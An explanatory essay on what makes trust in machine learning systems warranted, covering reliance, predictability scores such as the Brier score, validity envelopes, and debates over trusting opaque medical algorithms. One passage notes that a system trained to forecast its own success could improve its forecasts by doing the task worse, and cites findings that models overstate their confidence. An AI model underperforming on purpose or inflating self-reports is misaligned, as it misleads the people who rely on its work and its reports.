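# Predictability and understanding as conditions for trusting machine learning systems

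## What does it mean to trust a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals use such software to read scans, banks use it to score loan applicants, and a great many people ask it questions every day, mostly without knowing how it produces its answers. Some of them trust it because it has done well so far. Others would add that they can predict when it will do well or fail, or that somebody understands how it works, even if they don't. People disagree about how much each of these grounds is worth, partly because the word "trust" covers several different things.

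### Training, testing and two kinds of model

Suppose a developer wants software that labels chest scans as showing a tumour or not. The developer collects many scans that radiologists have already labelled and feeds most of them to a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. When the model's output for a scan disagrees with the radiologists' label, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds of this, the outputs mostly match the labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the early layers of an image model may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns.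 The training procedure finds these patterns without anyone choosing them, so the people who built a model can be unsure which patterns it contains.

A model can also do well on its training scans by memorising them, so the developer keeps some scans out of training and tests the finished model on those. If it labels 940 of 1,000 held-out scans correctly, the best estimate of its accuracy on further scans is 94%, provided that they resemble the held-out ones. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to admit younger patients, that estimate may no longer hold. Such a difference between the test cases and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

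The scan model is a narrow classifier, a learned model that assigns each input of one defined kind to one of a fixed set of labels. A large language model is much less bounded. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, and it generates open-ended output in answer to almost any request. In one morning, a general assistant sold by subscription may summarise a contract, comment on a drug dose, write a short program and, if the user has connected it to an email account, send messages. There is no list of its possible inputs from which to draw a fair held-out sample, and many of its outputs have no single right answer. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose systems, meaning that their performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky they turn out to be.

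### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A doctor who "trusts" the scan classifier may think well of it or may simply go along with its labels. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, distinguishes this attitude from the behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will perform, whatever the grounds for that expectation. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely that it will do what people rely on it to do, in the conditions where they rely on it.

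Trust and reliance are often correlated, but reliance also depends on other factors. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Lee and See describe experiments in which operators with little confidence in their own skill tended to favour the automatic controller, while those with high self-confidence and low trust preferred to work by hand. Something similar seems to be true of newer systems. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on people who seek health information from language models, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI without changing how far they trusted it. An experimenter who counts how often people accept a system's answers is therefore measuring reliance, and needs further evidence before calling it trust.

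Many philosophers think trust requires more than this, because a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray anyone (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*). The extra requirement concerns motives, which are a separate matter from what a system can do.

### When is trust warranted?

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) try to define what distinguishes good trust in an AI system from bad. Their first condition is vulnerability, meaning that a person trusts a system only if a bad outcome is possible and the person sees it as both possible and bad. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable in this sense because the borrower may default. A radiologist who settles on a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's label risks nothing by agreeing with it, so we can't infer trust from the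 agreement. This condition rules out a surprising amount of research. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed ERASER, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explainable language systems, and judged that only two or three of the tasks involved enough effort and high enough stakes for the question of trust to arise.

They then ask what the person trusts the system to do, and they call the answer a contract, which may be explicit or assumed. "Label these scans correctly" is one contract, "do not treat patients differently by race" is another, and a system may meet one but not the other. Whether a system meets a contract also depends on context. The same classifier can meet its contract on scans that resemble its training data and fail to meet it on scans with rare features. Somebody can write the scan classifier's main contract in a sentence. This is much harder for the general assistant, and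 a person who says only that they trust it has not specified what they expect it to do.

Trust in a contract is warranted, on this account, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Imagine doctors who trust the classifier because its screens look polished. Polished screens and accurate models do tend to go together, since a well-funded vendor can pay for both. But if someone quietly made the model worse, these doctors would trust it exactly as much as before. Their trust is unwarranted, and it stays unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never lets them down. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

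1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse, or swap it for one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

They also concede that methods for checking this in practice are underdeveloped. One difficulty is that a model can change after it is tested. If a hospital reads a good test report in January, its trust in the model is warranted at that point, because a worse model would have received a worse report. If the vendor replaces the model in March and nobody repeats the test, the hospital will trust the new model as much as the old one, whether or not it is as good.

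"Warranted" can also cover two kinds of trust that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. Trust is justified when good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. Through bad luck, a careful hospital can have justified trust in a system that is not trustworthy. People have only evidence to go on when they decide whether to trust a system, so the practical target is justified trust, which rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would change if that evidence changed.

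Evidence for trusting a system can come from inside or outside it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its output, and that process has to fit what the user already considers sensible. A radiologist will probably be reassured to learn that a classifier responds to the shape of a nodule, but not that it responds to the hospital's logo, even though both explanations are equally clear. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as shown by a test set, records from actual use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation as much as on the system. The test cases have to resemble future cases, the labels have to be correct,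 and the score has to measure what the system is trusted to do.

### Where the two conditions come from

The idea that trust rests first on predictability and then on something deeper comes from research on couples. *Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) divided trust in a partner into three components. Predictability is the consistency of the partner's specific behaviour, judged from past experience. Dependability concerns the partner's character, including whether they are honest and reliable, rather than just their past behaviour. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring in the future, which past behaviour cannot guarantee. The paper also proposed that trust rests on predictability early in a relationship, later on dependability, and on faith once the relationship is mature.

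Later evidence supports the three components of trust better than the order in which they are supposed to develop. The original study had only 47 couples, according to figures reproduced by PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological questionnaires, and Rempel has since called it seriously under-powered in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*. *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships* (Campbell and Camanto, 2025) reports a much larger study, which compared 387 people in relationships of less than six months with 460 people in relationships of more than five years. The same three components appeared in both groups, but people in new relationships trusted their partners as much as people in long ones did, if anything slightly more, on every component. The study did not follow the same people over time, so some kind of progression remains possible, but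 the scores show no sign of it.

Lee and See carried the scheme over to machines. They describe three bases for trust in automation:

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past. Reliability, predictability and ability all belong here.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Lee and See liken this basis to "understandability".
- Purpose is why designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

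Predictability as a condition for trust thus falls under performance, and understanding falls under process, though when Lee and See classify the terms in fourteen earlier accounts of trust, they place a "predictability" from 1967 under process. The bases are also not independent, since someone who watches a machine perform can guess how it works, and someone who knows how it works can estimate its performance in new situations. Lee and See also cite findings that trust with several bases is sturdier than trust with only one, though sturdy trust can still be mistaken.

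In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators began with faith in the automation because they had read a description of its purpose before seeing much of it. Dependability and predictability came afterwards. Lee and See concluded that trust in automation depends on whatever information is available, not on a fixed series of stages. For machine learning, this means that predictability and understanding are different kinds of evidence, not steps towards each other, and a person may have plenty of one without any of the other.

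### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, which leads people to misuse it. In one of their examples, the pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in charge while it crashed the aircraft. In another, an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of what a system can do distrust, which leads people to leave a capable system unused. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

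Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities. Jacovi and colleagues use it for the belief that a system will not keep its contract, which they regard as warranted and welcome if the system is bad. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which applies Lee and See's scheme to false statements from language models, avoids the confusion by calling the shortfall "undertrust".

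Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. They add that trust should also rise and fall by the right amount as capability changes, and should be specific to particular functions and situations. This last requirement matters most for a general assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time when it summarises contracts and 61% of the time when it comments on drug interactions. A user who uses it equally for both and treats every answer as 80% likely to be right is correct about the average, but trusts it too little on contracts and too much on drug interactions.

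Good performance can produce overtrust. People who trust a machine highly tend to monitor it less, so they miss its occasional faults, and their trust keeps growing. Lee and See describe studies in which people juggling several tasks often failed to notice when highly reliable automation broke down, whereas people who only had to watch it caught nearly every failure. The researchers found the same thing when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, to check whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result. Handing the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes did help them detect substantially more failures afterward. Making people more suspicious looks less promising. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* points to evidence that lower trust may not improve people's decisions about when to rely on a system and can lead them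 to avoid it altogether.

### Reliability, predictability and understanding

Reliability is the share of cases in a stated population for which a system's output is good enough. Predictability is how well a stated predictor, such as a radiologist or another program, can foresee which cases the system will do well on and which it will fail on. One can measure it by scoring the forecasts. Jacovi and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. A model that chooses between two labels is right half the time, no better than chance. Someone then finds a pattern in its errors, with fewer on some types of input than on others. The model's accuracy is still 50%, but a user who knows the pattern now has reason to trust it on the inputs where it does well.

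Understanding where a system fails can make it more useful than a more accurate system. Suppose a hospital can choose between two scan classifiers. Classifier A is right on 92% of scans, and nobody has found any pattern in its mistakes. Classifier B is right on only 80%, but it gets 99% of scans right from the hospital's newer machine and 61% from the older one, with each machine producing half the scans. A is more reliable, but B is more predictable, at least for anyone who knows which machine a scan came from. If the hospital has enough radiologists to read the older machine's scans themselves, B may well be the better purchase, but A is better if it has none to spare.

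So far a table of past results is enough, and nobody needs to know why B does badly on the older machine. Now suppose an engineer discovers that B responds partly to a small stamp that the newer machine prints in the corner of each image. The engineer has gained understanding, which is a grasp of how or why a system produces its outputs that lets a person answer questions about new cases. If the hospital plans to buy a third machine that prints no stamp, the engineer can warn it to expect trouble, which nobody could have predicted from the table. But B will be no more accurate until someone retrains it, and the radiologist still won't know which of the older machine's scans B will get wrong.

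### Who holds the understanding

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) says that a perfectly safe system that no stakeholder understands will meet with blind acceptance or blanket rejection. Stakeholders include many people, however, and it matters which of them understand the system.

A radiologist who knows about the stamp can disregard B's label for that scan. The developer can use the same knowledge earlier to retrain the model without stamps, but will not be present when an unusual scan appears. An outside auditor can warn the hospital or advise against the purchase. The patient, who has the most to lose, will usually know nothing about the stamp or the model. Simplifying the model may not help the patient much either. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a small decision tree, a model that works as a chart of simple questions, can be fully inspectable and still give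 a layperson no intrinsic trust. If the task takes expert knowledge, the layperson does not know what good reasoning about it looks like.

An expert's understanding of a system can support a non-expert's trust, but only as extrinsic evidence, because the non-expert relies on the expert's word. Jacovi and colleagues note that the expert need not be exposed to any risk from the system, and that what makes an expert worth believing is a question about trust between people. Developers generally know their systems best, but their word is less reliable because they also want to sell those systems and, as the *International AI Safety Report* observes, have incentives to keep important information proprietary. An independent auditor has less reason to exaggerate a system's merits but can examine only what the developer makes available. Lee and See mention that people trust engineers they have never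 met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A patient could trust an auditor's finding about a machine learning system in the same way, to the extent that comparable institutions train and regulate auditors.

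## What makes a system predictable, and how is that measured?

Predicting a system's output is a different task from predicting whether that output will be valid (correct, safe or otherwise acceptable by a stated measure). Either can be easy when the other is hard. For example, a hospital that hires an auditor for its scan classifier mostly wants to know which scans the classifier will get wrong, and has much less use for a list of the labels in advance.

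### Outputs and validity

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that an amateur watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster can expect Kasparov to win without being able to guess his moves. He also gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor expects to arrive but can't foresee any of the turns. Similarly, nobody has to foresee a chess program's moves to expect it to win.

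Yudkowsky says the amateur can predict that Kasparov will win because the amateur knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes he can achieve it. A commenter on the essay thought this made the matter too mysterious. The commenter argued that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, and that a consistent result is enough to show that some control system is at work, even inside a black box. The commenter's prediction therefore needs only a record of results, without the understanding of goals that Yudkowsky's explanation requires.

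*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which gives a formal account of predictability, includes the reverse case. If software labels every scan as clear, anyone can predict its output, but to predict where it will be wrong, they would have to find the tumours themselves.

People who rely on a system usually need to predict the validity of its outputs. They often use AI to get something they could not have produced, so an output they could foresee would be of little use. In one of the paper's examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes to be surprised by it, but wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience. Some people do need to predict the output itself, such as a pedestrian who needs to know which way a self-driving car will turn, though one could also count "turns where other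 road users expect" as part of the car's validity.

### A score for unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the problem with six imaginary systems that drive cars. All six have the same average validity, 62.5%, across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. For one system, knowing how winding the road is is enough to predict where it will do well, and for another, knowing how foggy it is is enough. Two more require both facts. The last two show no simple pattern and may not have one at all. A passenger about to drive into foggy mountains could learn a lot from a system's pattern but very little from its average.

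Comparing how predictable two systems are requires a way to score forecasts of their behavior. Suppose two systems read expense claims, and each reads 800 of 1,000 correctly. System A fails on exactly the 200 handwritten claims, while System B fails on 200 at random. For each claim, a clerk who can see whether it is typed or handwritten states the probability that the system will read it correctly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the results, counting a correct reading as 1 and a failure as 0. Perfect forecasts score 0, and higher scores are worse.

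For Reader A, the clerk can give a probability of 1 for typed claims and 0 for handwritten ones, and scores 0. For Reader B, the clerk's best forecast is 0.8 every time. The squared gap is 0.04 on each of the 800 successes and 0.64 on each of the 200 failures, which averages to 0.16. Forecasting 0.9 every time would score worse, at 0.17, and forecasting 1 every time would score 0.20. Statisticians call this scoring rule proper because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

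The paper defines unpredictability, in its simple form, as

$$Q(p, \mathcal{E}, F_b) = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $i$, $s$ and $u$ are the instance (here, one expense claim), the system and the user. $\mathcal{E}$ describes how often each combination of them turns up.
- $V$ is the validity of the outcome, and $v$ is the value it turns out to have, here 1 or 0. The true probability of each value is $p$.
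- $\hat{p}$ is a predictor, which takes the instance, system and user and returns a probability for each value of $V$.
- $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its average over the cases in $\mathcal{E}$ and over any chance in the results.
- $F_b$ is a family of predictors with budget $b$, which limits resources such as computing power, time, data or the number of adjustable parameters.

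$Q$ is therefore the lowest average score that any predictor in the family can reach. If the family consists of predictors that can see the type of claim, $Q$ is 0 for Reader A and 0.16 for Reader B.

Predictability depends heavily on the choice of family. A manager who sees only claim numbers can do no better than predict 0.8 every time for Reader A as well, and so scores 0.16 on both readers. In the driving example, the paper uses the family of logistic functions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the budget is the number of features. With a budget of one, only the two cars with the simplest patterns are predictable. With a budget of two, two more cars become predictable, but no logistic function of windingness and fog predicts the last two well.

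The paper also reports scores from a real competition in which AI agents had to navigate a series of simulated tasks. Predicting the overall success rate for every attempt would have scored 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176, and a model that also used three features of the task, including the size and distance of the reward, reached 0.154. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which agent was playing.

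Some unpredictability is pure chance, which no predictor can remove, however large its budget. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Similarly, if Reader B's failures are truly random, no predictor can average below 0.16. But if B fails exactly on the claims that carry a faint watermark nobody has noticed, a predictor that could detect the watermark would score 0. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard* that errors which look like chance can turn out to be ignorance once somebody finds the pattern. A bad score therefore shows only that one attempt at prediction failed, and the system may still be predictable. $Q$ can also overstate how predictable a system is for most users, because it is based on the best predictor in the family and most users have a worse one.

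The simple form also assumes the system has no memory and the mix of cases stays the same. In the full version given in the paper, forecasts can depend on everything that has happened so far and look ahead by a stated amount of time. This allows for users who change their requests as they learn what works.

### Reading the scores

The scale of the Brier score depends on how often the system succeeds. If a claim reader is right 99% of the time and fails at random, a forecast of 0.99 for every claim scores about 0.01. That score makes the reader look far more predictable than Reader B, although nobody can tell which claims it will misread. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report a version that uses a correction by the statistician Robert Winkler, in which a perfect predictor gets 1 and one that always gives the system's average success rate gets 0. On this scale, the clerk scores 1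 for Reader A and 0 for both Reader B and the reader that is right 99% of the time.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure two parts of predictability separately. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, and the usual measure is how often a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A guesser gets 0.5 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. If 80% of a system's claims are correct, a forecast of 0.8 for every claim is perfectly calibrated but does not separate the correct claims from the wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and had them rate their own confidence. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, but discrimination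 had generally improved on only one of the two sets of tasks.

### The validity envelope

A forecast is useful mainly because it can tell people where to use the system. The validity envelope is the set of conditions under which people can predict that a system will perform acceptably. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the largest part of $\mathcal{E}$ where average validity is at least some level $\omega$ and the forecasts score no worse than some level $\sigma$. If an accounts department requires 95% validity, Reader A's envelope is the typed claims, which make up 80% of the work. Reader B has no envelope at any required validity above 80%, because the clerk cannot pick out a group of claims on which Reader B does better than average.

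Pacchiardi and colleagues rank cases by the forecast chance of success, reject those with the lowest chance, and plot the system's accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. Reader A's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% once the clerk has rejected a fifth of the claims, while Reader B's stays at about 80% however many the clerk rejects. The "predictably valid region" is their term for the share of cases left when the error rate first falls below a chosen limit. If the department tolerates a 10% error rate, that region is 80% of claims for A and 0% for B.

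*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, reformatted messy data. A separate predictor estimated the chance of success for each case, and the researchers rejected cases where the estimate was below 1%. This removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers, raising the share of valid answers from 55.2% to 69.2%. Nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong. A higher threshold would have removed more errors, but also more correct answers.

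### Should predictability come before performance?

Predictability can't take strict priority over performance, because a claim reader that fails on every claim has an unpredictability of 0, the same as one that never fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority, but it accepts this problem and recommends a trade-off. It looks for systems where every more valid alternative is less predictable and every more predictable alternative is less valid. Pacchiardi and colleagues also decline to rank systems by predictability alone, because a model that always failed would rank first.

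Predictable failure can still be useful. Suppose Jacovi and colleagues' two-label classifier, which is right half the time, judges loan applications, half from salaried people and half from the self-employed. It is right on 90% of the salaried applications and 10% of the self-employed ones. A loan officer who knows this can follow its advice for salaried applicants, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time. Knowing the pattern also lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09.

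Reversing the advice works only because there are two labels. A user who knows that an assistant's summary of a contract will be wrong still doesn't know what is in the contract. Jacovi and colleagues also warn that successfully anticipating a system's behavior does not show that trust in it is warranted, because the success may depend on something that will be missing in other situations. The stamp that the hospital's newer scanner prints would be one example.

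The hospital's choice between its two scan classifiers depended on whether it had radiologists to spare. Such a choice also depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a new Reader C is right on 90% of claims but fails at random. With Reader A, a careful clerk can process the 200 handwritten claims by hand, leaving no errors. Reader C makes 100 errors, which the clerk can find only by checking all 1,000 claims. Reader A is the better choice whenever an error costs more than twice as much as processing a claim by hand.

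Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other performs better overall but fails at random. They judge the first car safer, which is reasonable if a human can take over after dark. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, where a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The case for putting predictability first is strong when errors are serious and someone can handle the cases where the system is expected to fail, and weak otherwise.

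### Who makes the forecast

The formula leaves open who or what the predictor is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers people, the system itself and an outside model.

People can learn a system's weak spots if the pattern is simple enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers judge objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that worked out the answer, for no gain or loss. Accepting Marvin's advice therefore made money on average only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. The workers moved closer to the best strategy as they played. They did better when one short rule, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when two rules were needed, and generally did worse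 when the objects had more visible features. One worker, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first learned to override it on small red ones, then on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers designed the errors to follow short rules and the workers learned the result after every decision. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait months to find out whether a label was right. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not really trying, which may also have excluded some who tried and failed.

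Knowing the pattern in a system's failures can also help people avoid them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study with a combat game in which researchers planted faults in the AI. One version failed whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. A participant who understood this could lure the enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may therefore make a better teammate than a more capable one.

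The system itself can provide confidence estimates. For narrow classifiers, conformal prediction can turn these estimates into sets of labels that contain the right one at a chosen rate. In the GPT-3 test, the models' own confidence gave slightly better Brier scores (0.096 to 0.122) than the outside predictor (0.125 to 0.144). But getting this estimate requires running the system on every case, and the estimate draws only on what that system has learned. Training one system both to do a task and to forecast its own success also creates a conflict, because the system could improve its forecasts by doing the task worse. Self-reports can also be badly inflated. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance.

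An assessor is an outside model that learns to predict a system's successes and failures from records of its past results. It can use information that the system lacks, such as whether stronger systems failed on similar cases, and developers can build separate assessors for accuracy, safety or cost. An assessor can also use the system's internal state before any output appears, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). However, it needs a record of results and may still predict poorly. Most of the simple assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues built for language models did about as well as a constant forecast.

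None of the three is best everywhere. On questions about the results of scientific experiments, *SciPredict* (2026) found that human experts' ratings of difficulty tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own reports did. But in mathematics and programming, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people judge difficult.

### Before or after the output

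*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls a forecast anticipative if it is made before the system runs and reactive if it is made after the output is available. A user who decides not to ask a chatbot about a drug dose has made an anticipative forecast, while a filter that blocks an offensive reply makes a reactive one. Anticipative forecasts avoid running the system on cases where it is likely to fail, and they are the only option when an action takes effect immediately.

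Seeing a system's output may not always make it easier to judge whether the system has succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three language models attempt 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance of success before and after. For all three, the earlier estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better (0.62 before against 0.58 after, 0.64 against 0.55, and 0.53 against 0.51), though with only 100 tasks, each difference could be chance. A plausible-looking answer may distract from the difficulty of the task. On one task, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% once the finished code was available, but the code did not work. When the researchers instead prompted the models to look for bugs in the finished code, two of the three distinguished successes from failures about as well as, or better than, they had beforehand.

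## Can a record of correct results justify trust in a system nobody understands?

An assessor can learn to forecast a system's failures from a table of its past results alone. Some philosophers go further, and think good evidence of past success can justify believing a system's outputs even when nobody understands how it produces them. Their debate began with computer simulations, such as climate or epidemic models, and later moved to machine learning.

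### Opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning the steps that matter to whether the result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the limits of the human mind mean the person could never know them all. Humphreys compares this with a mathematical proof, where the relevant steps depend partly on the reader, since one mathematician may treat a step as an essential part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. But no human can examine every relevant step of a large simulation, because the computer performs too many of them too fast.

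Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to follow a computation. The person may have no access to the steps, for instance because the computer discards them as it goes. Or the person may have a complete printout that is too long for anyone to survey as mathematicians survey a proof. A program that only prints "hello world" need not be opaque to someone who already knows how the machine's circuits work, but most scientific computing is far more complex.

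An engineer can print every weight in the scan classifier's network and redo any single multiplication by hand, but there are far too many to redo them all. Even redoing them all would only confirm the arithmetic, and would not explain why that arithmetic picks out tumours.

### Goldman's espresso machine

If people had to check every step before believing a result, nobody could justifiably believe the results of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. Goldman gives the example of a reliable espresso machine, where one good cup makes it likely that the next will be good too. If the machine is bad, a good cup is luck and is no reason to expect another.

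Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It holds that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. The belief could be that Arctic temperatures will rise, or that the simulation's results are accurate enough for their intended use. "Reliable" means that the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time, so an occasional error does not make it unreliable.

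On its own, this formula is too permissive, because doctors who trust a classifier for its polished screens would be justified whenever the classifier happened to be reliable. Goldman does not require further justification of the process, but Durán and Formanek do, because scientists spend a great deal of effort checking their methods. A researcher who calls a simulation reliable has to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, one well-known simulation of segregation starts from a random distribution, so its results are unreliable if the random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

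Reasons to trust a system can come from four sources. Researchers can verify that a program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can test robustness by checking whether differently built models agree, as one team did with two epidemic simulations, one representing individual Italians and the other whole populations linked by travel. They can look at which methods have worked or failed before. Finally, they can consult experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expertise a weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

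### Why accuracy is not enough

Only part of this evidence is a record of results in the ordinary sense. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

- Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, but also how the developers handled their data and how well the system tolerates a change of domain.
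- Scientific practice includes the concepts, theories and expert knowledge that went into the system.
- The social construction of reliability is what happens once other people examine the results, try to replicate them and argue over whether to accept them.

Durán's main example is a system with excellent scores of the first type and nothing of the second. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to label ID photos as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photos, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 for discrimination, so it separated the two groups well. Durán takes this figure to mean that the network labelled 95% of faces correctly, but discrimination and accuracy are different measures. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had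 apparently found some real difference between the two original sets of photos.

Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable, because nothing in it connects facial features to any accepted theory of crime. The best reason for a reliabilist to care about this, even if the network keeps getting the answers right, seems to be that background knowledge is evidence about new cases. If no known mechanism links faces to crime, the difference the network found is more likely to be an accident of how these photos were collected, and it may be absent from the next collection.

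Social scrutiny can also narrow a claim that the other evidence supports. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Others warned that the drug could expose some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, to other viruses. The researchers largely accepted this limit on their claim, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. Durán, the main defender of computational reliabilism, concludes that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for justified belief.

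### Believing a diagnosis and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if dose-AI is reliable, even without an explanation of how it reached that dose.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation would help. To explain an opaque system, developers often add a second program that, for example, produces a heatmap of what influenced a diagnosis. But the doctor can't follow how the second program works either, so the doubt only moves to that program. This objection is weaker than it seems, because checks of reliability lead to further checks in the same way, and people can test an explaining program much as they test the system it explains. Durán and Jongsma later call transparency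 "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

They do not claim that a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the finding and put safety first. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) had already argued that reliabilism does not supply the moral justification that some high-stakes decisions need.

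In the commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) agree that a doctor can be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But they doubt that one can always separate the question of what to believe from the question of what to do. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the system is opaque, the doctor and patient can't find that judgement, so they can't disagree with it.

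They also object that a good record can hide mistakes. Suppose an algorithm judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear, the algorithm rightly assumes the worst. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still assumes the worst, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have done harm. The mistake is hard to notice because a patient who stays well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised controlled trials would reveal the problem, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would not.

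In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma stress that their list of indicators has no fixed ranking and is open to additions, such as measures of a system's uncertainty. They also say that physicians need not become programmers but should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. They do not discuss the factory or the need for trials. They could presumably add trials to the list, but a list that can be extended to meet every objection gives a hospital little help in deciding when it has enough evidence.

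### Aspirin and human judges

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that modern clinicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works. London suspects that people who insist on interpretable algorithms think medical expertise is easier to explain than it is. If careful testing can justify using a drug, it should also be able to justify using an algorithm.

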